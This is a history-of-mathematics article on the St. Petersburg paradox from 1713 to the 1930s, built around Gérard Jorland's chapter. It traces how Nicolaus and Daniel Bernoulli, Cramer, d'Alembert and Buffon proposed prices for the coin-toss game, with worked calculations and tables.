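# Gérard Jorland's history of the St. Petersburg paradox, 1713–1937

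## Jorland's chapter, the rule of fair price and the problem of 1713

The St. Petersburg paradox is a problem in probability theory about the price of a gamble. Someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. The player receives one coin if heads comes on the first toss, two if it comes on the second, four if it comes on the third, and so on, doubling with each toss. The usual way to price a gamble is to calculate its expectation, or expected value, by multiplying each possible payout by its probability and adding up the results. For this game the expectation is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay even twenty coins to play. The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the first version of the problem in 1713.

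Gérard Jorland's history of the St. Petersburg paradox, "The Saint Petersburg Paradox, 1713–1937", is a 34-page chapter published in 1987. It ends with the papers of Karl Menger and William Feller in the 1930s. The bibliography of Neugebauer (2010), *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, lists an earlier version that came out at Bielefeld in 1983. According to Salomon (2018), *Obituary*, Jorland (1946–2018) was a French philosopher and historian of science who worked in Paris and first became known for a book on the historian Alexandre Koyré. His chapter belongs to the first volume of *The Probabilistic Revolution*, which grew out of a research group that Lorenz Krüger led at Bielefeld in 1982–83. Daston (2007), in *The History of Emergences*, doubts that anyone could have assembled such a group before Ian Hacking's work of 1975 made the history of probability a subject of its own.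 Barnard, reviewing the two volumes in *Taking Philosophy a Bit Too Far*, counted eight historians and six philosophers among the members but only one mathematician and one mathematical statistician. The group studied the spread of probability into science, policy and daily life between about 1800 and 1950, but Jorland's history starts almost a century earlier, with the older theory of games of chance.

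On the first page Jorland writes that "the paradox in the St.Petersburg problem is that there is a paradox". Teira opens *A note on the normative dimension of the St. Petersburg paradox* with this line and uses it to ask why an infinite answer troubled anyone. The calculation contains no error, but the answer troubled the mathematicians of 1713 because they took the expectation to be the fair price of a gamble, the stake that gives neither party an advantage.

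Ergodos (2014), in *The Enigma Of Probability*, divides the replies into three groups, citing Jorland and a 1988 history by Jacques Dutka for the division but wording it independently. Some writers accept the infinite price in theory and point out that no real bank could pay the larger prizes. Others keep the mathematics and argue that people do not value money in proportion to its amount. The rest want to change the theory or reinterpret it, usually so that it does not apply to a single play.

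### The price of an unfinished game

The idea of a fair price for a gamble came from the practical question of how two players should divide the stakes when their game is interrupted. For example, they might stake equal sums on who first wins five rounds, but have to stop when one has won three and the other has won one. In the mid-1650s, Blaise Pascal and Christiaan Huygens both answered that each player should take the amount for which they could fairly sell their position to a third person.

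In the passage that Teira translates, Pascal uses the language of contract. Players give up ownership of the money they stake and receive in exchange a right to expect whatever chance may bring them on the agreed terms. They may also break off the game, and each then recovers a share in proportion to what they could rightfully expect. A division is just if players have no reason to prefer either taking their share or playing on. Teira traces this thinking to the sixteenth-century Spanish Dominican Domingo de Soto, who likened a wager to the insurance of cargo at sea, since in both cases people put money at risk by voluntary agreement. The evidence for a direct link is fairly thin, consisting of some shared vocabulary and a lawyer among Pascal's friends who could have passed the doctrine on. Teira's contrast between Soto and Huygens is better supported. Soto left the price to the prudence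 of the parties, provided that the reward stayed in proportion to the risk, whereas Huygens gave a definite number.

Huygens published the proof in 1657. He began from the principle that an expectation is worth the sum that would buy an equal expectation in a just game. Suppose that a person has equal chances of receiving *a* or *b*, and call the value of this position *x*. Huygens constructed a game that nobody could call unfair: two players each stake *x*, have the same chance of winning, and agree beforehand that the winner will hand *b* to the loser. The pot is 2*x*, so the winner keeps 2*x* − *b*. Let that remainder equal *a*:

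2*x* − *b* = *a*, and therefore *x* = (*a* + *b*)/2.

Each player now has equal chances of *a* and *b*, and has paid *x* for them. If the payouts are 7 and 3, for instance, both players stake 5, and the winner takes the pot of 10 and gives the loser 3.

The same formula solves the interrupted game. The leader needs to win two more rounds and the opponent four. If the leader wins the next round, the opponent must win four in a row, so the leader's position is worth 15/16 of the pot. If the leader loses it, the leader still needs two rounds and the opponent needs three, and working back from the end of the game gives a value of 11/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the leader's current position is worth their average, 13/16.

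Adding players extends the construction to longer lists of cases, and in general the fair price is the sum of the payouts, each multiplied by its probability. But Huygens does not mention probability in his proof for two cases, which relies on the symmetry between two people who have staked the same sum at the same risk. The expectation entered mathematics as a just price, and people only later interpreted it as a forecast of average winnings.

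### A die thrown until it shows six

Nicolaus Bernoulli (1687–1759) knew this rule from both mathematics and law. He was the nephew and pupil of Jacob Bernoulli, the leading theorist of probability of the day, and took a doctorate in law at Basel in 1709 with a thesis that applied Jacob's methods to legal questions, including marine insurance. Popular accounts sometimes confuse him with his cousin Nicolaus, the brother of Daniel Bernoulli. Salov (2014), in *"The Gibbon of Math History". Who Invented the St. Petersburg Paradox?*, traces one source of the confusion to a sentence in Carl Boyer's standard history of mathematics, which seems to credit Daniel and his brother. The paradox's inventor never worked in St. Petersburg. Its name comes from the journal of the academy there, in which Daniel published a solution in 1738. Neugebauer finds the phrase "Petersburg problem" first in a 1768 memoir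 by Jean le Rond d'Alembert, and refers to Jorland on the same point.

On 9 September 1713 Nicolaus sent five problems to Pierre Rémond de Montmort, the French author of a treatise on games of chance. In the last two, B throws an ordinary die until a six appears. In the fourth problem A pays B one coin if the six comes on the first throw, two coins if it comes on the second, three on the third, and so on, and the task is to find B's expectation. The fifth problem is the same except that the payments are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16; or 1, 3, 9, 27; or the squares 1, 4, 9, 16; or the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64. Nicolaus wrote that most of this was not difficult, but that Montmort would find in it "something most curious". *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (Bernoulli and Montmort, 2013) gives the exchange in English.

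Montmort replied on 15 November that the two problems had no difficulty, since one had only to sum series whose numerators were squares, cubes and the like, and Jacob Bernoulli had shown how to do it. He was right about squares and cubes, since the expectations are 66 and 1,086 coins. But he passed over the doubling and tripling payments, whose series diverge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* partly excuses him on the ground that d'Alembert's ratio test for divergence dates only from 1768. That seems generous, because one hardly needs a test to see that a series diverges when its terms keep growing.

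Nicolaus supplied the working himself on 20 February 1714. Call B's expectation in the fourth problem *x*. With one chance in six B throws a six at once and receives one coin. With five chances in six B misses, and then faces the same game again with every payment one coin higher, a position worth *x* + 1. So

*x* = (1 + 5(*x* + 1))/6, which gives *x* = 6.

Summing the infinite series leads to the same answer. Now let the payments double. After a miss B faces the same game with every payment twice as large, a position worth 2*x*, and the equation becomes

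*x* = (1 + 10*x*)/6, which gives *x* = −1/4.

A game in which B can only receive money appears to be worth less than nothing. B's expectation is the sum of a series that grows without limit. The first term is 1/6, and each later term is 5/3 of the one before, because the chance of reaching the next throw is multiplied by 5/6 while the payment doubles. The first ten throws contribute about 41 coins, and the first twenty more than 6,800. The usual formula for a geometric series, the first term divided by one minus the ratio, again gives (1/6)/(1 − 5/3) = −1/4, but it holds only for ratios below one. Nicolaus's equation tacitly depends on the same condition, because solving it means subtracting 10*x* from both sides, which is valid only if *x* is finite.

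Nicolaus's phrase "more than infinity" comes from this −1/4. He suggested that one might call a fraction with a negative denominator greater than 1/0, "if it is permitted to speak thus". His reasoning seems to be that 1/3, 1/2 and 1/1 increase as the denominator falls and 1/0 is infinite, so a denominator below zero must make the fraction larger still. He cared more about the consequence, which was that by the accepted rule B ought to pay an infinite sum for the game. B would then be certain to lose, because it is "morally impossible" that no six should turn up in a finite number of throws. Something is morally impossible when its probability is so small that a sensible person treats it as zero.

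From this Nicolaus concluded that the just value of an expectation is not always the average of the payouts weighted by the number of cases that yield them, which, he wrote, "is against our fundamental rule". He proposed to count very improbable cases as nothing, however large the payment. He wondered whether even the 6 coins of the fourth problem were too much, and he thought a ticket in a very large lottery with one or two great prizes was worth less than its proportional share of the prize money. He was already trying to change the mathematical rule itself, which Ergodos believes almost nobody has tried.

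Neugebauer goes further and holds that Nicolaus designed the game to find out how small a probability must be before people may ignore it. Jacob Bernoulli had wanted magistrates to set such a limit for the courts, for example at 99/100 or 999/1000 of certainty, and Nicolaus knew the proposal well. The 1714 letter fits this reading, but the 1713 letter contains only the question and a hint of something curious, so Neugebauer's account of the motive remains a good guess.

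Montmort's answer of 24 March 1714 is perhaps the clearest early statement of the paradox. He agreed that the fourth problem gives 6. He could not believe that the advantage in the doubling game was infinite, or more than infinite, but he also could not abandon "our lemma, which must be generally true", and he had no way to reconcile the two. In later letters to Bernoulli, he promised a full treatment, for which he had enough notes to fill sixteen pages, then excused himself in December 1716 as "absent-minded and lazy". He died in 1719, and nobody has found the manuscript.

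### Half a coin for every toss

The die has dropped out of the story since 1728, when the Geneva mathematician Gabriel Cramer replaced it with a coin. The payments stay at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The chance that the first heads comes on toss *n* is 1/2^*n*, and the payout is then 2^(*n*−1) coins, so every possible length of the game adds the same amount to the expectation:

(1/2^*n*) × 2^(*n*−1) = 1/2.

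| First heads on toss | Probability | Payout in coins | Added to the expectation | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 512 | 1/2 | 5 |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | 524,288 | 1/2 | 10 |

Because there is no last toss, the sum passes every finite amount, but it grows slowly. The first forty tosses add only 20 coins to the expectation, and the fortieth carries a prize of about 550 billion coins with a probability of about one in 1.1 trillion. Changing from a die to a coin also removes the odd negative fraction. Nicolaus's method now gives *x* = 1/2 + *x*, which no finite number satisfies, and the geometric formula gives one half divided by zero, so the expectation is simply infinite rather than more than infinite.

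The game's infinite expectation is not a logical contradiction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. The Russian mathematician Alexandr Khinchin made a similar point in 1925. In Salov's translation, he denied that the game involved any mathematical paradox and said only that the expectation does not always match people's everyday ideas about it. A series can diverge without violating any theorem, and an inconsistency arises only when someone adds a claim about what a player ought to pay. The encyclopedia gives one inconsistent set of claims: the game is worth more than any finite amount, the buyer knows that the winnings will be finite, and it is irrational to knowingly pay more than one will receive. Nicolaus recognized the core of this problem in 1714, when he noted that B would always lose at the infinite price.

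The difficulty does not depend on an infinite expectation. Ergodos points out that every real coin has a slight bias, so the expectation may be finite or infinite depending on which face ends the game. If heads ends the game and tails comes up 49 times in a hundred, the expectation is 25.5 coins, which is finite but still more than Cramer thought any person of good sense would give.

For the mathematicians of 1713, the added claim was the old one that the expectation is the just price. Suppose that the player pays 20 coins for the game with a fair coin. Under Huygens's rule, this price is unjust to the other party, and a judge who applied the rule would have to order a further payment however much the player had already paid. Most people would instead think the price unjust to the player, who gets back less than 20 coins in 31 games out of 32. Nicolaus still saw the problem as one of justice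 in 1732, when he told Daniel that the task was to find what one player owes another "according to justice or according to equity", and that the pleasure people take in money had no bearing on it.

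## Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli on the worth of money, 1728–1738

Gabriel Cramer found the problem in Montmort's book and wrote to Nicolaus Bernoulli about it from London on 21 May 1728. His letter survives in the correspondence that Bernoulli and Montmort had begun fifteen years earlier. Cramer thought that mathematicians value money by its quantity, while people of good sense value it by the use they can make of it. The expectation is infinite only because the prizes are enormous when the first heads comes very late, such as on the hundredth or thousandth toss. Cramer wrote that such a prize would please him no more than 10 or 20 million coins would.

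To get a price from this idea, he set a limit of 2^24 coins (16,777,216) and treated every larger prize as equal to it. The prizes for the first 24 tosses lie below the limit, so each toss still adds half a coin, which makes 12. The prize for toss 25 is exactly 2^24 coins and adds another half. From then on the prize stays the same while its probability keeps halving:

12 + (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 12 + 1 = 13 coins.

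This is the first use of a bounded utility function, one that never rises above a fixed ceiling. The exact ceiling matters little, since doubling it adds only half a coin to the price.

Cramer's answer of 13 is correct, though Daniel Bernoulli, who later printed the letter, thought it should be 12. Daniel argued that a player who has reached the 25th toss is already sure of the maximum, and so can ignore whatever comes after. But the player has one chance in 2^24 of getting that far, and the maximum is 2^24 coins, so this case adds one coin to the expected value, which Daniel left out.

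Cramer was not satisfied with the limit either, because 100 million coins do give more pleasure than 10 million, though not ten times as much. In a postscript he supposed instead that the worth of money grows as the square root of its amount, so that 40 million coins give twice the pleasure of 10 million. The moral expectation is the sum of the worth of each payout multiplied by its probability:

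(1/2)√1 + (1/4)√2 + (1/8)√4 + (1/16)√8 + … = 1/(2 − √2) ≈ 1.71.

This number, 1.71, is measured in units of worth. The price is the sum of coins whose loss would cause as much pain as the game is expected to give pleasure. Since *x* coins have a worth of √*x*, that sum is 1.71 squared, or about 2.9 coins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 2.9 as the expected utility, which conflates the game's expected worth with its price. Cramer thought 2.9 closer to the common estimate than 13, but he doubted that anyone could find a really reasonable assumption about the worth of money.

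Nicolaus replied in July that people refuse to pay 20 coins because they are almost certain to lose, not because they consider what millions would be worth to them. He suggested that they treat every prize above 20 coins as impossible. That leaves the prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 coins and gives a price of 2½, which he wrote as 2 in 1728 and corrected in 1732. But he admitted that nobody can say exactly when a probability becomes small enough to ignore.

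Cramer answered in September that he had never claimed to guess people's motives. He had looked for a reason why he himself *must* not pay an infinite price, whatever most people actually do. He also thought his method more practical, because he could find his own limit for riches by consulting himself but could never fix the point at which a probability becomes zero.

### From a small gain to a logarithm

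Daniel Bernoulli, then at the academy in St. Petersburg, took longer to arrive at the same idea. When Nicolaus sent him the coin game in October 1728, Daniel first attributed the paradox to the small chance that the game would last more than 20 or 30 tosses. Later he wanted to consider how much the other player could afford to pay. Nicolaus accepted neither answer. In 1730 he asked Daniel to suppose that A had to play the game once with B, and to say how much A must pay immediately to get out of it.

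In July 1731 Daniel sent him the draft of a new theory. The paper appeared in Latin in 1738, and its standard English translation is Bernoulli (1954), *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*. It opens with a lottery ticket that pays either nothing or 20,000 ducats, with equal chances. The ticket's expectation is 10,000 ducats, but Daniel thought a very poor man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and a rich man would be unwise not to buy it for 9,000. If both are right, people cannot all value the ticket by the same rule. So he replaced the amount of each gain with its *emolumentum*, which translators render as utility, and calculated the expectation as before.

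He then needed to know how utility depends on money. His premise was that a small gain has a utility proportional to its size and inversely proportional to the wealth that the person already has. Let *x* be present wealth, d*x* a very small gain and d*u* its utility. Then, for some constant *b*,

d*u* = *b* d*x*/*x*.

Adding up all the small gains that take a person from an initial fortune *a* to a larger fortune *x* gives

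*u* = *b* log(*x*/*a*).

The utility of a gain therefore depends on the ratio by which it increases a fortune. Going from 100 ducats to 200 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The constant *b* has no effect on prices, because it multiplies both sides of every comparison.

Daniel supported the premise by comparing two people. One has 100,000 ducats and the other 100,000 half-ducats, and each has an income in proportion. A ducat should mean to the first what a half-ducat means to the second, so gaining one ducat brings the second person twice as much utility as the first. The argument is plausible but not a proof, because it assumes that the two feel the same about equal numbers of different coins. Daniel acknowledged exceptions, such as a prisoner who owns 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom. Condorcet later called the choice of the logarithm arbitrary.

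He also defined wealth broadly, to include food, clothing and above all the ability to earn. A beggar who collects ten ducats a year would hardly accept fifty to never beg or earn again. If he holds out for a hundred, his wealth is a hundred ducats, even though people would say he owns nothing. By this definition, only someone starving to death has no wealth. The definition matters because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, which would make losing everything infinitely bad.

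The value of a gamble to a person is the certain fortune that has the same utility as the gamble, minus the fortune the person already has. With logarithmic utility, the certain fortune is the product of the possible final fortunes, each raised to the power of its probability. For two equal chances, this is the square root of their product. Someone with 100 ducats should thus value the lottery ticket at √(100 × 20,100) − 100, or about 1,318 ducats, and should gladly sell it for 9,000. A buyer at 9,000 ends up either 9,000 ducats poorer or 11,000 richer, so the purchase raises expected utility only for someone with more than 49,500 ducats.

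### What the game is worth to rich and poor

For the St. Petersburg game, a player with a fortune of *a* ducats has one chance in two of ending with *a* + 1, one in four of ending with *a* + 2, one in eight of ending with *a* + 4, and so on. The value of the game to this player is

(*a* + 1)^(1/2) × (*a* + 2)^(1/4) × (*a* + 4)^(1/8) × (*a* + 8)^(1/16) × … − *a*.

If the player owns nothing, *a* disappears and every factor is a power of two:

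1^(1/2) × 2^(1/4) × 4^(1/8) × 8^(1/16) × … = 2^(1/4 + 2/8 + 3/16 + 4/32 + …).

The exponents add up to 1, so the game is worth 2 ducats. Bernoulli gave round figures for other fortunes, which a fuller calculation confirms.

| Player's fortune in ducats | Daniel's value for the game | Closer value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 10 | about 3 | 3.04 |
| 100 | about 4 | 4.39 |
| 1,000 | about 6 | 5.97 |

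For large fortunes, each doubling of wealth adds only about half a ducat to the game's value. Daniel remarked that only someone with a tremendous fortune would have good reason to pay 20 ducats to play, and by his formula that fortune is roughly 290 billion ducats. With these prizes, the game's value is finite for every finite fortune, but in 1934 Menger showed that prizes that grow fast enough make it infinite again.

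All of these figures are selling prices. They give the smallest sum for which someone who already holds the chance should part with it. A buyer is in a different position, because the stake leaves the buyer's fortune before any prize arrives. The highest price *x* that a buyer should pay satisfies

(*a* + 1 − *x*)^(1/2) × (*a* + 2 − *x*)^(1/4) × (*a* + 4 − *x*)^(1/8) × … = *a*.

A person with 10 ducats, for example, should refuse to sell the chance for less than 3.04 ducats but should pay no more than about 2.88 for it. Daniel noted that the difference becomes negligible for large fortunes. It is greatest for someone who owns nothing. The chance is worth 2 ducats to that person, who has no money to buy it.

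### A cargo from Amsterdam

The new rule also implied that players lose by making wagers that are perfectly fair by Huygens's rule. Suppose two players own 100 ducats each and stake 50 on an even chance. Each will end with either 50 or 150 ducats, which by Daniel's rule is worth √(50 × 150), or less than 87. Both players therefore lose more than 13 ducats in value by playing. For a player with 200 ducats who stakes the same 50, the loss is only a little over 6. Daniel concluded that people should avoid dice altogether.

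Insurance works the other way, since both parties can gain from a price that the old rule would call unfair. In Daniel's example, a St. Petersburg merchant named Caius has bought goods in Amsterdam that will fetch 10,000 rubles if they arrive. Five ships in a hundred sink on this route at that time of year, so the average loss is 500 rubles, but nobody will insure the cargo for less than 800. Let *x* be the rest of Caius's fortune. Without insurance he has nineteen chances in twenty of ending with *x* + 10,000 and one of ending with *x*. With insurance he is certain of *x* + 9,200. The two choices are equally good when

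(*x* + 10,000)^19 × *x* = (*x* + 9,200)^20,

which gives *x* = 5,043 rubles. A similar equation gives the smallest fortune with which someone could sensibly offer the insurance.

| Premium in rubles | Caius should insure if his other wealth is below | The insurer's wealth should be above |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 5,043 | 14,243 |
| 600 | 20,478 | 29,878 |

At a premium of 800 rubles, a merchant with 4,000 rubles besides the cargo and an insurer with 20,000 both gain from the contract. The English translation says that nobody, however rich, should insure the cargo for a premium of "less than five hundred rubles", whereas the French translation, Bernoulli (1985), *Esquisse d'une théorie nouvelle de mesure du sort*, also rules out exactly 500. The French fits the mathematics better, because a premium equal to the average loss pays an insurer nothing for bearing the risk.

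Daniel used the same method to recommend splitting a cargo between ships. Sempronius has 4,000 ducats at home and goods worth 8,000 abroad, and one ship in ten sinks. By Daniel's rule the goods are worth 6,751 ducats to him if they all travel in one ship and 7,033 if he divides them equally between two. Using more ships would raise the figure toward the expectation of 7,200, but never above it.

### What one player owes another

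When Daniel sent Nicolaus the draft, he added that the Bernoullis who had lost everything in the bankruptcy of a Mr. Muller might have kept some of it if they had followed his advice to divide their risks. Nicolaus replied on 5 April 1732 that nobody needed the theory to know this. If a dealer has one chance in ten of failing, a loan of 1,000 coins to him is worth 900. Splitting the loan equally between two such dealers leaves its worth unchanged but reduces the chance of losing everything from 1/10 to 1/100. People in Basel already said that one should not put too many eggs in one basket. Nicolaus also asked what a lender should do if he had no opportunity to divide the money.

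Nicolaus's main objection in the letter of 1732 was that Daniel's theory, however ingenious, did "not solve the knot of the problem". For Nicolaus the question was still what one player justly owes another. He pointed out that everyone considers a game fair when two players bet equal sums on equal terms, although by Daniel's own theory the pleasure of winning does not equal the pain of losing. The objection is strong, because under Daniel's rule the same game is worth 3 ducats to one player and 6 to another, and a judge who has to set a price between them needs one number. Nicolaus still thought that one could determine the price exactly by combining Daniel's theory with Cramer's idea and his own rule of ignoring very small probabilities, but he did not say how.

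Daniel's published account of this letter is milder. He writes that Nicolaus was "in no way dissatisfied" with the theory for people who evaluate their own prospects, but thought the case different when a third person has to judge between the players. Daniel answered that he had dealt with this in his second paragraph. There he concedes that the highest judges might well apply the old rule, but says the matter calls for deliberation, not judgment.

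That sentence is central to a dispute among historians. Teira reports that Lorraine Daston argued in 1988 that Daniel solved the paradox by moving expectation from law to economics. On her view, he stopped calculating just prices and began to model how a person decides, treating the gambler's utility as a psychological quantity. Teira argues that Daniel instead replaced the just price, a norm for judges, with prudent deliberation, a norm for individuals risking their own money.

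Daniel's Latin words are *iudicia* for judgments and *consilia* for deliberations. Teira points out that in the moral theology of Aquinas and Soto, judgment was a matter of law, whereas *consilium*, which can mean either deliberation or advice, was a matter of prudence. He adds that *emolumentum* usually meant the benefit a person draws from something, and did not contrast an inner feeling with an outward gain. Bernard Bru complicates the first point in his notes to the French translation of Bernoulli, where he considers the second paragraph a probable answer to Nicolaus's letter of 1732. If so, Daniel wrote it to defend a theory he had already worked out, and it is weaker evidence of his original aim.

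Even without that paragraph, the paper reads more like advice than description. Daniel calls people foolish or well advised, and he condemns fair wagers that people plainly do accept. Cramer was equally clear in 1728 that he was asking what he must do. But there is some psychology in both. Cramer measured worth by pleasure and sorrow, and Daniel allowed that one ducat can mean more to some people than several ducats mean to poorer people. Daston also seems right about the change of setting, since Daniel applies his rule to merchants' cargoes and takes no example from the courts. Teira does not place Jorland on either side, and cites his chapter only for its opening line and as an overview of the mathematics.

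Jallais, Pradier and Teira explain in *Facts, Norms and Expected Utility Functions* why description and advice are so hard to separate here. Daniel claimed that sensible people, particularly merchants, already follow his rule by instinct, and that others would do well to copy them. His advice therefore depends on the claim about merchants, for which he offered very little evidence. Caius is invented, and Daniel does not compare the calculated thresholds with the fortunes of any real merchants or insurers.

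## D'Alembert, Buffon and Condorcet on small chances and repeated play, 1754–1787

Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli changed the value of the prizes, but Nicolaus wanted to change the probabilities, setting them to zero for prizes so unlikely that they were "morally impossible". He took the idea from his uncle Jacob. Neugebauer explains that Jacob needed such a threshold because no finite number of observations makes a conclusion completely certain.

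The idea is hard to calculate with, and Nicolaus's letter of July 1728 in Bernoulli and Montmort shows why he wavered between prices of 2 and 2½ coins. He wanted to ignore the prizes of 32 coins or more, which together have a probability of 1/64 + 1/128 + … = 1/32. But the prize of 16 coins also has a probability of 1/32, so by the same standard he had to ignore it too, which leaves a price of 2. He then tried a second argument, in which he ignored only single prizes with a probability below 1/32, which ought to keep the prize of 16 coins. He did not know which argument was better.

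### What a coin can do in nature

D'Alembert, the scientific editor of the *Encyclopédie*, thought that the accepted probabilities were wrong. As early as 1754, in *Croix ou pile*, he questioned the usual odds of throwing heads at least once in two tosses. These are 3 to 1, because three of the four possible combinations contain heads. D'Alembert objected that a player who throws heads on the first toss never makes the second, which leaves only three cases and odds of 2 to 1. But these three cases are not equally probable, since heads on the first toss has a probability of one half.

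In his 1761 memoir *Reflections on the Calculus of Probabilities*, D'Alembert named the St. Petersburg game as a case where the ordinary rule of expectation seems to fail. He also considered a simpler bet, which pays 2^100 crowns if heads first comes on the hundredth toss and nothing otherwise. Its expectation is one crown, but D'Alembert thought nobody should pay even that, because heads will certainly come before then, "although not necessarily".

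D'Alembert gave a fuller account in "Doubts and Questions on the Calculus of Probabilities" in 1767. He grants that a hundred heads in a row are mathematically as possible as any other particular sequence of a hundred tosses, but doubts that they are physically possible, meaning that they ever occur in nature. In his view, the infinite price came from the false assumption that the game can last forever. This is mistaken, because the infinite sum includes only games that end, so ruling out the endless game does not change it. To get a finite price, d'Alembert had to rule out or discount long games that do end, and he also went on to argue for this.

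D'Alembert's evidence came from what people expect. Players who see ten heads in a row say that someone has tampered with the coin. Nobody expects twenty successive kings to reign for an average of 70 years, although any one king might. Someone who finds 25 pieces of type that spell *Constantinopolitanensibus* will not believe they fell that way by chance. People are right to be suspicious, but only because another explanation is available. A loaded coin makes ten heads far more likely than a fair coin does, so the run is a reason to doubt the coin, but it does not show that a fair coin cannot produce ten heads.

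The Marquis de Condorcet, d'Alembert's former student, explained why a run looks less probable than a mixture. His *Élémens du calcul des probabilités*, published posthumously in 1805, uses the example of biribi, a lottery game with 70 numbers. Two draws can produce 4,900 ordered pairs, and a 3 followed by another 3 has the same probability, 1/4,900, as a 3 followed by a 10. People notice the first pair because only 70 of the 4,900 are doubles, and they overlook the second because it resembles thousands of others.

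One of d'Alembert's examples also counts against him. He imagined a lottery of 2,000 tickets with a single prize of 20 million francs. The expectation of a ticket is 10,000 francs, and he was sure that nobody would pay that much, though he noted that somebody must win. If people refuse a ticket that can win, their refusal to pay 20 coins for the St. Petersburg game does not show that they think long runs are impossible.

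D'Alembert saw that a sharp limit on the length of runs would be odd. If twenty heads in a row can never happen, nineteen in a row can hardly be as possible as any mixed sequence of the same length. He concluded that the probability of a run must fall gradually below its accepted value as the run gets longer, but thought nobody could state the law governing this fall.

A simple example shows what such a law would do. Divide the accepted probability of a game that ends on toss *n*, 1/2^*n*, by 1 + *bn*², where *b* is some positive number. That toss then adds

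2^(*n*−1) / (2^*n*(1 + *bn*²)) = 1/(2(1 + *bn*²))

to the expectation instead of one half. For large *n* these amounts shrink like 1/*n*², so their sum is finite. It comes to about 7.6 coins if *b* is 0.01 and about half a coin if *b* is 1. The choice of *b* therefore settles the price, and nothing in the game settles *b*.

The new probabilities also no longer add up to 1. With *b* at 0.01, their total is only 0.95. Scaling them all up to total 1 raises the price to 8 coins, but it also raises the chance of heads on the first toss to 0.52, so the coin is no longer fair.

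Neugebauer, drawing on Isaac Todhunter's history of 1865, reports a later proposal by d'Alembert that avoids this fault. Each toss that fails to end the game slightly raises the chance that the next one will. Suppose the first failure raises the chance from 50 to 55 percent and it stays there. The probabilities now add up to 1, and the game is worth exactly 6 coins. The difficulty is that earlier tosses must somehow affect later ones.

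D'Alembert also made a prediction that conflicts with the accepted theory. In *Extracts of Letters on the Calculus of Probabilities*, he wrote that if 2^100 players each tossed a coin a hundred times, he would bet without fear that none of them would throw all heads or all tails. By the ordinary calculation, he would win this bet only about 14 times in 100. Nobody can carry out this test, but shorter runs of tosses can test the same idea, and Buffon had already collected some.

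### A man of fifty-six

The French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon heard of the problem from Cramer in Geneva in 1730 and published his treatment of it in 1777, in an essay on "moral arithmetic". Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) translated the essay into English in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*. Buffon agreed with Cramer that money loses worth as its amount grows, but he also thought that people should treat probabilities below a certain limit as zero and, unlike Nicolaus, he had a reason for the limit he chose.

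Buffon argued that no fear is stronger than the fear of death. By his mortality tables, the odds are 10,189 to 1 against a man of 56 dying within the next 24 hours, and a healthy man of that age does not worry about it. He concluded that no hope or fear with a probability below 1/10,000 should affect anyone. In the St. Petersburg game, the thirteenth toss has a probability of 1/8,192 and the fourteenth 1/16,384, so only the first thirteen terms count. Each is worth half a coin, so the price is 6½ coins.

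In a letter of March 1762, Daniel Bernoulli approved of the method but objected to the number, because the tables include people who are already ill and do fear death. He suggested 1/100,000 for the healthy. Buffon replied that such a large correction was hardly necessary and would not affect his main conclusions. For this game Buffon was nearly right, since a limit ten times smaller adds only 1½ coins.

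| Proposal | Probabilities to ignore | Tosses that still count | Price in coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolaus Bernoulli, 1732 | 1/64 and below | 5 | 2½ |
| D'Alembert, 1764 | 1/128 and below | 6 | 3 |
| Buffon, 1777, second limit | below 1/1,000 | 9 | 4½ |
| Buffon, 1777, first limit | below 1/10,000 | 13 | 6½ |
| Daniel Bernoulli, 1762 | below 1/100,000 | 16 | 8 |

Later in the essay, Buffon introduced his second limit, 1/1,000, arguing that because people fear death far more than anything else, they can ignore larger chances of lesser things. He claimed that this limit makes the game worth 5 coins, but he got that figure by including the tenth toss, whose probability of 1/1,024 is already below the limit. He had just obtained the same figure by experiment.

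### Two thousand and forty-eight games

Buffon had a child toss a coin until 2,048 games were complete. According to Hey and colleagues, this may be the first statistical experiment on record. The third column shows the numbers expected from the accepted probabilities.

| Game ended on toss | Payout in écus | Games predicted | Games observed | Total paid in écus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,060 | 1,060 |
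| 2 | 2 | 512 | 494 | 988 |
| 3 | 4 | 256 | 232 | 928 |
| 4 | 8 | 128 | 137 | 1,096 |
| 5 | 16 | 64 | 56 | 896 |
| 6 | 32 | 32 | 29 | 928 |
| 7 | 64 | 16 | 25 | 1,600 |
| 8 | 128 | 8 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 256 | 4 | 6 | 1,536 |
| 10 or later | 512 or more | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Buffon gives the total as 10,057 écus, an average of about 4.9 per game. His printed counts add up to only 2,047 games and 10,056 écus, so he probably recorded 1,061 games that ended on the first toss.

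The counts are good evidence against a memory as strong as the one in the example of a coin with a memory. The child made 1,992 tosses after at least one failure, and 987 of them, or 49.5 percent, ended a game, well below the 55 percent in that example. A sample of this size might not reveal a much weaker memory.

The trial is much weaker evidence of a price, because the average payout depends on how many games people play. Buffon noticed this himself. In 2,048 games he expected 1,024 payouts of one écu, 512 of two, 256 of four and so on. Each group contributes 1,024 écus, so the eleven groups give an average of about 5½ écus per game. The same reasoning gives 5 for 1,024 games, 4½ for 512, and 10 for about a million. Buffon dismissed the last case because a million games at two minutes each would take more than thirteen years of six-hour days, though by his own figures it would take almost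 sixteen. He settled on 5 as a middle value, but this reflects how long people can play. In the twentieth century Feller proved a theorem about how the average grows with the number of games.

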